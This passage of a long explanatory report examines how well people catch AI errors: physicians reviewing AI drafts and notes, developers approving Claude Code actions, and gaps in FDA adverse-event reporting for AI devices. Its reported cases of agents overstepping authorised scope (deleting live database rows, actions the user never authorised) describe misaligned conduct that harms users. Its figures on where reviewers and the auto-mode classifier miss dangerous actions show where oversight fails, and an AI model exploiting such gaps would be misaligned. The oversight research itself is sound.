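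Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited. But 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to address each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates. So between 20% and 40% edited each draft but left the error in place. An auditor who took every edit as evidence of a careful check would misjudge these cases.

In live use, clinicians send far fewer drafts unchanged. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found pilots in which clinicians used 12% to 20% of the drafts. In one, use later rose to 36%, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

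When clinicians use few AI drafts, fewer errors reach patients, even if the clinicians read carelessly. If they used one draft in five, picked wrong drafts as often as right ones, and missed two-thirds of the errors in the drafts they used, about 13% of the wrong drafts would reach patients with the error intact. But clinicians also discard drafts for their tone or irrelevance, so the share they discard doesn't measure how many errors they catch. If developers fix the tone and clinicians use more drafts, more errors could get through, even if the error rate stays the same. Some of those errors would be dangerous. In a simulation that Hu and colleagues include, with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death if nobody corrected them.

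AI note-taking tools, often called AI scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's record of it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts for errors and found that 18% omitted something they would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 5.3% had an error that risked serious harm if it stayed in the record. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan, and another incorrectly recorded that a patient had diabetes.

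The physicians who rated these drafts also had to correct them, so the percentages leave out every error they missed, and the pilot can't provide a catch rate.

Data on edits do not show how many errors physicians caught. In the 960 notes with such data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians edited 85% of the notes, but only about a third of the rated drafts had any error, so much of the editing was probably a matter of style.

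Human review works well for some errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks wrong in its sentence, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. *For the record* warns that clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to identify. In the Davis pilot, physicians reported omissions more often than any other error, even though these are the errors they are most likely to miss.

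### Warnings and explanations

A warning next to a doubtful recommendation can raise the catch rate. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. The physicians evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

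That is about half the loss in the team's earlier trial, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Physicians saw both cues together, so it is unclear which one reduced the loss. The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more reliable than it is. There was no particular reason for the three rating models to share errors that the researchers had planted, but they may share ChatGPT's own mistakes, and the physician could then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

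Explanations are a more popular remedy. In theory, clinicians who can see the AI's reasoning will spot its flaws, but the evidence is mixed. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 images, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Seeing only the AI's prediction improved their accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and reduced it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. When a language model added a written explanation, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1. The explanation made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Overall accuracy still rose more with explanations than without them, because the AI was usually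 right.

Physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from an image. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, but without AI their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct diagnoses for a wrong prediction to change. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* is therefore too generous in concluding that clinicians "were not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance". Better evidence that expertise helps is that medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did on the same task.

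Physicians gained 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 points with the bare prediction, but this difference was not statistically significant, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. Xu and colleagues also counted the participants who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians with written explanations, the share was 19 points higher if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, but this advice is based on the difference in deference, since final accuracy was similar in either order.

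Radiologists seemed to benefit more from explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The experiment gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others each saw one kind of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone, and the paper credits the explanations with helping them find the model's errors.

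The paper's own figures cast doubt on this. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, much like those who saw only the answer (25% to 31%). GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the plain answer), so radiologists may simply have received better answers. In cases where the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, the reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists did clearly worse with the ranked list, giving the model's wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Perhaps a list of alternatives gives the impression that someone has already considered them.

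*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### From vignettes to patients

Clinicians look better in trials with real patients. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 patients at two Chinese medical centres to use a chatbot called PreA, or not, before seeing a specialist. PreA took the patient's history and wrote the specialist a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. To test whether specialists adopted its conclusions uncritically, the researchers trained a classifier on a sample of 876 clinical notes to tell consultations with PreA from those without. The classifier did little better than chance, with an F1 score (a combination of precision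 and recall) of 0.57. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments also did not differ significantly between consultations with and without PreA.

Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" against the direct adoption of AI-written content. It is good evidence that the specialists did not copy the reports, but the design made copying difficult, because the specialists read each report on the patient's phone for about 15 seconds. The researchers also planted no errors in the reports. If the specialists followed PreA's mistakes in a handful of cases, the notes as a whole would have looked much the same. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' in two-thirds of cases, which could mean that the specialists followed PreA or that both were right.

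Large screening trials measure the combined effect of AI and clinicians on patients. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method. Even with any errors the radiologists accepted from the AI, cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the readers missed, were no more common with AI than with the standard method (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000).

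This is compatible with the low catch rates among Dratsch's radiologists, because a low catch rate does limited damage when the AI is seldom wrong. Experimenters make errors common because they would learn almost nothing about how physicians handle errors if 20 physicians met only one in every 200 drafts. The AI output was wrong in half the cases for the physicians who saw flawed advice in Qazi's first trial, in 30% of Dratsch's test mammograms and in 22% of Biro's drafts. The average loss in such an experiment can't carry over to a clinic. If a wrong recommendation causes a loss of 28 points and one in 20 is wrong, the average loss is 1.4 points, a tenth of the average loss in Qazi's trial.

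How much CORA helped physicians depended on how often it was wrong. Physicians gained about 16 points when CORA was right and lost about 18 when it was wrong. Since it was wrong in only an eighth of the decisions, they gained almost 12 points overall. If CORA had been wrong half the time and physicians had reacted the same way, they would have done slightly worse than with no help.

They might have reacted differently. A physician who meets an error in half the cases may grow suspicious and check everything, in which case vignettes overstate the catch rate in practice. Biro and colleagues suspected that even their physicians grew less vigilant because most of the 18 drafts were sound, and a clinic's drafts may be sound for days at a time. But a doctor with a real patient can ask another question, examine the child or look up last week's blood test, and has more reason to do so than a volunteer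 with a written case. Vignettes hold nearly all of this constant, so they cannot show whether the catch rate in a clinic is higher or lower than one-third.

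## Do people keep catching errors when they approve AI actions all day?

The physicians in Biro's experiment reviewed 18 drafts, while a software developer who uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, may face dozens or hundreds of approval requests in a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of the requests.

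Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a separate AI model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous or beyond what the user authorised. The approving user and the classifier are intermediaries doing the same job, so their catch rates can be compared.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving the request did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

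The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. The testers caught only 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having them review every command too would have reduced the misses to 110.

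Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team subscribers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about a deleted file than a developer would. The experiment also measured only responses to dangerous commands, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode doesn't block everything. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's employees, it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. The decline over a session is less certain than the overall gap because, unless the dangerous command appeared at a random time, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

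These weaknesses could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. To match auto mode, developers protecting their own work would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Fatigue doesn't explain most of the gap, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

### Approvals in real use

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people object when they have something substantial to read, but it doesn't measure how often they catch errors, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design.

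Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In those sessions, the user makes no approval decisions, so there is no record of them for an overseer to review.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

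This comparison is much weaker than the experiment, because it includes only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. The same percentages would then give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones, so harm would be more common in automatic sessions, the reverse of what the flagged sessions show. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

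### When the user's limits are unclear

The classifier does far worse when a request doesn't make clear what the AI is allowed to do. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Anthropic had reported 17%, based on 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workloads.

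Newer software did better on the same tasks but still missed about half of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 such actions (54%). Across three companies' products, 132 of 143 such actions broke rules that the user had never stated. When the request included the rules, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%.

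Nobody gave these tasks to human reviewers, so we can't tell from them whether people would have done better. But a user who asks an agent to delete old files knows whether that includes a colleague's files, and the classifier may not. The user can say so once, at the start, which takes much less sustained attention than checking hundreds of commands for violations.

### Why people miss rare errors

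Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Psychologists have studied similar conditions in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of cases, but 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

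The usual explanation is that after many images with no target, people learn to inspect less of each one before deciding it is clear. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes this as a low quitting threshold, which makes responses faster but leaves many targets unexamined. A developer who has approved 50 harmless commands might similarly read only the first few words of the next one.

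Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare, over nine months. When six radiologists later read all 100 together, they missed a much smaller share of the cancers than the hospital's radiologists had in routine work. This is one reason to expect a lower catch rate in a clinic than in Biro's experiment, where errors were common.

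How often people catch a target may depend on how rare its particular kind is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly corrects an AI's small mistakes could therefore still miss a dangerous mistake of an unfamiliar kind.

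A more accurate AI can lower its reviewers' catch rate, but this rarely cancels the benefit of fewer errors. At Wolfe's miss rates, people checking 1,000 cases would miss 35 of 500 targets if half the cases contained one, and 3 of 10 if 1% did. A 50-fold drop in targets would therefore cut misses about 12-fold.

Some of these misses happen because people press the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people answer too quickly when targets are rare, and that they miss far fewer if they can correct their last answer. An undo button could help with AI approvals for the same reason, but only for actions the software can reverse.

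Other remedies have a poor record. Wolfe's team tried seven, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people find rare targets was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. This also increased false alarms.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to recognise mistakes as well as pay attention, and automation can reduce the practice they need to do so. Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

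Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to both tasks. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

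Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An operator who has only been watching may control the plant like a beginner, just when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must suddenly take over from a machine doesn't have that time. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills. She recommended regular manual control or simulator practice, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training.

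The best-known evidence that AI has this effect on clinicians comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the tool was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after.

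Before the tool arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate in 648 examinations done without AI was 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

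The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The endoscopists may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment didn't account for.

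Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That is also lower than the original 28.4%, though not significantly so after adjustment. If the tool helps at all, this suggests that something besides lost skill reduced detection in those months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the tool's benefit, because regular use of AI had already made endoscopists worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison.

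A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after AI was removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, although some of the less experienced endoscopists performed few examinations in the last phase.

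The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, it would be more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill, and breaks from AI might prevent it. Sánchez's review of the wider research on clinicians found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Neither colonoscopy study measured how well endoscopists catch the AI's mistakes, though someone who finds fewer polyps unaided would probably also miss more of the polyps that the AI fails to mark.

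### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in their 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to do their own work while supervising the agent, which produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. They take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, they also get less practice at the work and become less able to judge it.

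Anthropic's experiment and the research on rare targets give good reason to think that attention suffers. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is much weaker. For that claim, the paper relies partly on developers' own accounts and on a study of brain activity in people writing essays.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, at least for skill. But many Claude Code users adapted by switching off approval requests, which made their work easier but did not make them better at catching errors.

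The paper partly accepts another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but points out that explanations help only people with enough attention to study them and can also encourage misplaced trust. The dermatology experiment supports this reply, since written explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong predictions. Better software also can't give a tired reviewer a break or reduce their workload.

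*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that we can't count on well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, to make human oversight unnecessary. According to the paper, that would take advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and flexible systems serving people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes. Training AI on people's approvals doesn't solve this either if the people approving are tired.

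The paper proposes six groups of remedies and recommends combining them.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's; the agent waits for explicit verification before a consequential step |
| Design of decisions | Limits on what the agent may do without approval; review of a finished batch of changes; automated checks |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Records of review times and override rates; planted errors |
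| Training | Regular work without AI; practice in judging AI output |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts |
| Design of roles | Reviewers who have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving and have no volume targets |

Planting errors directly measures how often reviewers catch them, and Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind. It is less convincing as a way to make reviewers catch more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment in which inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a machine's failures would make operators distrust it. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted might limit that harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that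 employers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then learn to score well without reviewing any better.

Changing which decisions reach a person looks more promising. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. If the classifier blocks 89% of the dangerous requests and 0.4% of the rest, as in Anthropic's separate tests, it blocks 89 dangerous requests and about 400 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only these 489, almost one in five would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 before. Wolfe's results suggest that the person would then catch a larger share of the dangerous ones. Auto mode only partly works this way, because Claude usually responds to a block by looking for a safer route or asking the user, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

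The other 11 dangerous requests would go through without anyone seeing them. A person who reviewed all 100,000 requests at the testers' average catch rate would let about 86 dangerous ones through, so the classifier is still a much better check. But if it missed 54% of dangerous requests, as it did when users left their limits unstated, 54 would go through. Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm system stops working properly. The person reviewing blocked requests could not notice, because they would never see the dangerous requests the classifier approved.

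## Why do medical records and safety reports miss the AI's part in a harm?

Suppose an AI tool marks a chest scan as clear, a radiologist agrees, and eight months later the patient learns they have lung cancer. The patient's record contains the scan and the radiologist's report. Unless the hospital saved the AI's result, the record doesn't show that the AI also cleared the scan, or whether the radiologist saw its answer before deciding. A colleague who reviews the case will probably conclude that the radiologist missed a tumour, without learning that the AI missed it too.

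### From the bedside to the regulator

Before a regulator can learn about the AI's part, someone has to notice the harm, suspect the software, know that it contains AI, and file a report. The single reporting rate in the hospital example is the product of steps like these. If each step succeeded half the time, people would notice 500 of 1,000 harms, suspect the software in 250, know in 125 cases that it contained AI, and report about 62. Someone who doesn't know about the AI may still report the software, but researchers looking for AI problems may not find that report.

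*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives three reasons why people under-report harm from medical devices in general: they don't know how to report a problem, they don't connect the event with the device, or they work in a place where people rarely report anything. When a clinician stands between the AI and the patient, people are more likely to miss the device's connection to the event, because the clinician's own decision is an obvious explanation for what went wrong.

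Safety reports also rarely show clinicians catching an AI's mistakes. Of 266 reports to the US regulator between 2015 and October 2021 about devices that use machine learning, only 11 described a user who stepped in before a problem did harm, for example by stopping an overdose of insulin or radiation. Users must have caught far more errors than that, but when a clinician corrects an AI's mistake, nobody is hurt and there is little reason to tell a regulator.

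### What a device report contains

The regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), keeps these reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, while individual clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a report gives the device's name and manufacturer, the type of event (such as death, injury or malfunction), the dates, a short description, and the manufacturer's comments. None of these fields is for the AI's output or what the clinician did with it, so a reader learns about either only if someone wrote it into the description.

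It is also hard to tell which reports concern AI. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 20 regulators' device databases and found that most did not label devices that use AI. The FDA keeps a list of AI devices, but the criteria for inclusion are unclear, and Ong and colleagues doubted that some of the devices belonged on it. Researchers therefore have to match device names on a list like this with those in MAUDE, and they miss reports when the names differ.

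Some AI errors don't fit the FDA's categories. Manufacturers must report a malfunction, meaning a failure to perform as intended, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, ask whether a device malfunctions when it gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of having a disease. One patient's case can't settle this, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of no disease. If only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no single case would reveal it. Likewise, if a maker promised that its tool would find 90% of tumours, the tool is working as intended when it misses one in ten.

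### What researchers found in the reports

Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 (25.2%) were possibly related to the AI and that 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The share that might involve the AI is therefore between 25% and 60%, depending on the unclear cases, and even the lower figure counts links that are only possible.

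Babic and colleagues used a larger dataset, covering 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports (63%): a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor for home use. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, so the high counts don't establish that these two are unusually dangerous. Babic and colleagues also note that their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

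None of the reports gave the event's location, 32% lacked its date, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% lacked the date and 13% lacked the occupation. Without a place and a date, an investigator can't find out which version of the software was running or which patients it was serving.

The event types could also mislead. Two of the 943 reports recorded the death of a glucose monitor user, but nothing in either description suggested that the device was involved. In another case, software that simulates blood flow through the heart's arteries gave a false negative for a patient who later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The maker, HeartFlow, reported an injury, then concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software was sound. Anyone counting event types would have included all three cases as harm from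 AI devices.

Much of what does reach MAUDE has little to do with AI. Of the 266 reports from 2015 to 2021, 184 were about one model of mammography machine, and many of the problems were mechanical, such as parts that moved unexpectedly or a scan that stopped halfway. Only 25 reports were mainly about an error in the algorithm.

More recent counts are larger but don't make the AI's part any clearer. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 for devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may still involve AI errors, since a surgeon who sees a wrong position on a screen may not know what caused it.

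Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no match for 826 (91%). Those 826 included 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so about half of the recalled devices had no report that the researchers could find. However, some recalls start with a manufacturer's own tests rather than a report, and matching by name may have missed some reports.

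The reports are still useful. In Ren and colleagues' data, 21 of the 77 devices with a report or notice were recalled (27%), compared with 2.7% of the rest. A report is therefore a good reason to look closely at a device, though a lack of reports is only weak evidence that it is safe.

In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health counted 244 stand-alone AI devices in product categories that had never had a report or a recall, including tools for detecting cancers and fractures. It considers three explanations: nobody uses the devices, they never fail, or nobody reports the failures. The third is the most likely of these, but another explanation is that the radiologists who use the tools correct some of the errors, and any error they miss looks like their own.

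### A disputed sinus operation

The Reuters investigation centred on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. In the roughly three years before the announcement, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Between the announcement and November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, roughly nine times as many a year. At least 10 people were injured, according to the reports, and most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were.

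Two patients had strokes after an artery was damaged, and both sued, alleging that the AI contributed. One of them also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies both patients' allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation in which something went wrong. It also said there was no credible evidence of a causal link between the AI and any injury.

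Integra is right that the reports are limited as evidence. The same rise could have occurred with no change in risk if surgeons used TruDi in nine times as many operations after 2021, and Reuters gives no figures for use. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both of the operations in the lawsuits, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device.

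It is also hard to tell whether the AI was to blame. Acclarent said the machine learning was used to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and find the shortest valid path between two points. The alleged errors were mostly about the position of instruments, which a navigation system has to track with or without AI. The AI could have caused these errors, but so could a tracking fault, a badly aligned scan or the surgeon.

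The reports are still a cause for concern, and Integra's reply goes too far if it means otherwise. They are a reason to collect the evidence that would settle the question: how many operations took place before and after the change, which software version was used in each, and a recording of what the screen showed compared with where the instrument was. The maker and the hospitals are far better placed than an injured patient to provide this evidence.

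### The moral crumple zone

When the cause of a harm is unclear, people may blame whoever was closest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what the system did, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, while Elish also points to automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. Case studies like this show that blame can shift to an operator, but they don't measure how often this happens.

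The device reports contain possible examples. A home heart monitor reported a normal rhythm for five people who were having heart attacks, and at least one of them put off seeking help. The manufacturer attributed these events to user error because it had stated in the instructions that the device could not detect heart attacks. That statement was accurate, but someone with chest pain would predictably take "normal" to mean that their heart was fine. Medtronic, which makes AI-assisted implantable heart monitors, told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the 16 or more incidents in which its monitors reportedly failed to recognise abnormal rhythms. It later told Reuters that the device itself had missed only one abnormal rhythm, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

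Only 18 of the 266 reports concerned problems with how people used a device, but 10 of those 18 involved harm to a patient (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 that concerned problems with the device itself (13%). Mistakes in use may be more dangerous, but manufacturers, who wrote 241 of the reports, may also be more inclined to blame the user when a patient has been hurt. The reports don't show which explanation is right, because nobody independent checked the cause.

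Some evidence points the other way. HeartFlow recorded an injury under its own product's name even though it blamed an analyst, and the TruDi lawsuits are against companies. Users also make mistakes, as when the owner of a glucose monitor got a wrong reading after using an expired cartridge of test strips. There is good evidence that manufacturers often blame users, but much less that they are usually wrong to do so. Babic and colleagues propose independent investigations of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files the report, which would help show whether that blame is usually wrong.

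### When treatment changes the outcome

An overseer might try to avoid the problems of reporting and blame by comparing an AI's predictions with what happens to patients. But a prediction can change the outcome it predicts because people act on it, an effect called performativity. TREWS, for example, is an alert system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians who received the alerts ordered antibiotics sooner, and fewer patients died in hospital. When the antibiotics prevent septic shock, the alert looks like a false alarm.

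Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk of some complication. If the model is right and nobody acts, there will be 300 complications. If doctors give everyone a treatment that halves the risk, there will be 150. Now suppose the model has decayed and the true risk is only 15%, and the treatment does nothing. There will again be 150 complications, so the count is the same whether the model is useful or predicts twice the true risk.

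The overseer can distinguish these cases if some patients go untreated. Suppose doctors treat 800 of the 1,000 and choose the other 200 at random:

| Situation | Complications among 800 treated | Complications among 200 untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, treatment halves the risk | 120 | 60 |
| Decayed model, treatment does nothing | 120 | 30 |

The treated patients look the same in both situations, but the untreated ones can be used to check whether the model still works. In practice, doctors don't choose at random which patients to treat. If they leave the 200 healthiest-looking patients untreated, and those patients' true risk is 15%, 30 of them will have complications even though the model is accurate.

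### Watching the untreated patients

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and the FDA, shows that an overseer can detect a change in a model by watching only untreated patients, provided one of two assumptions holds.

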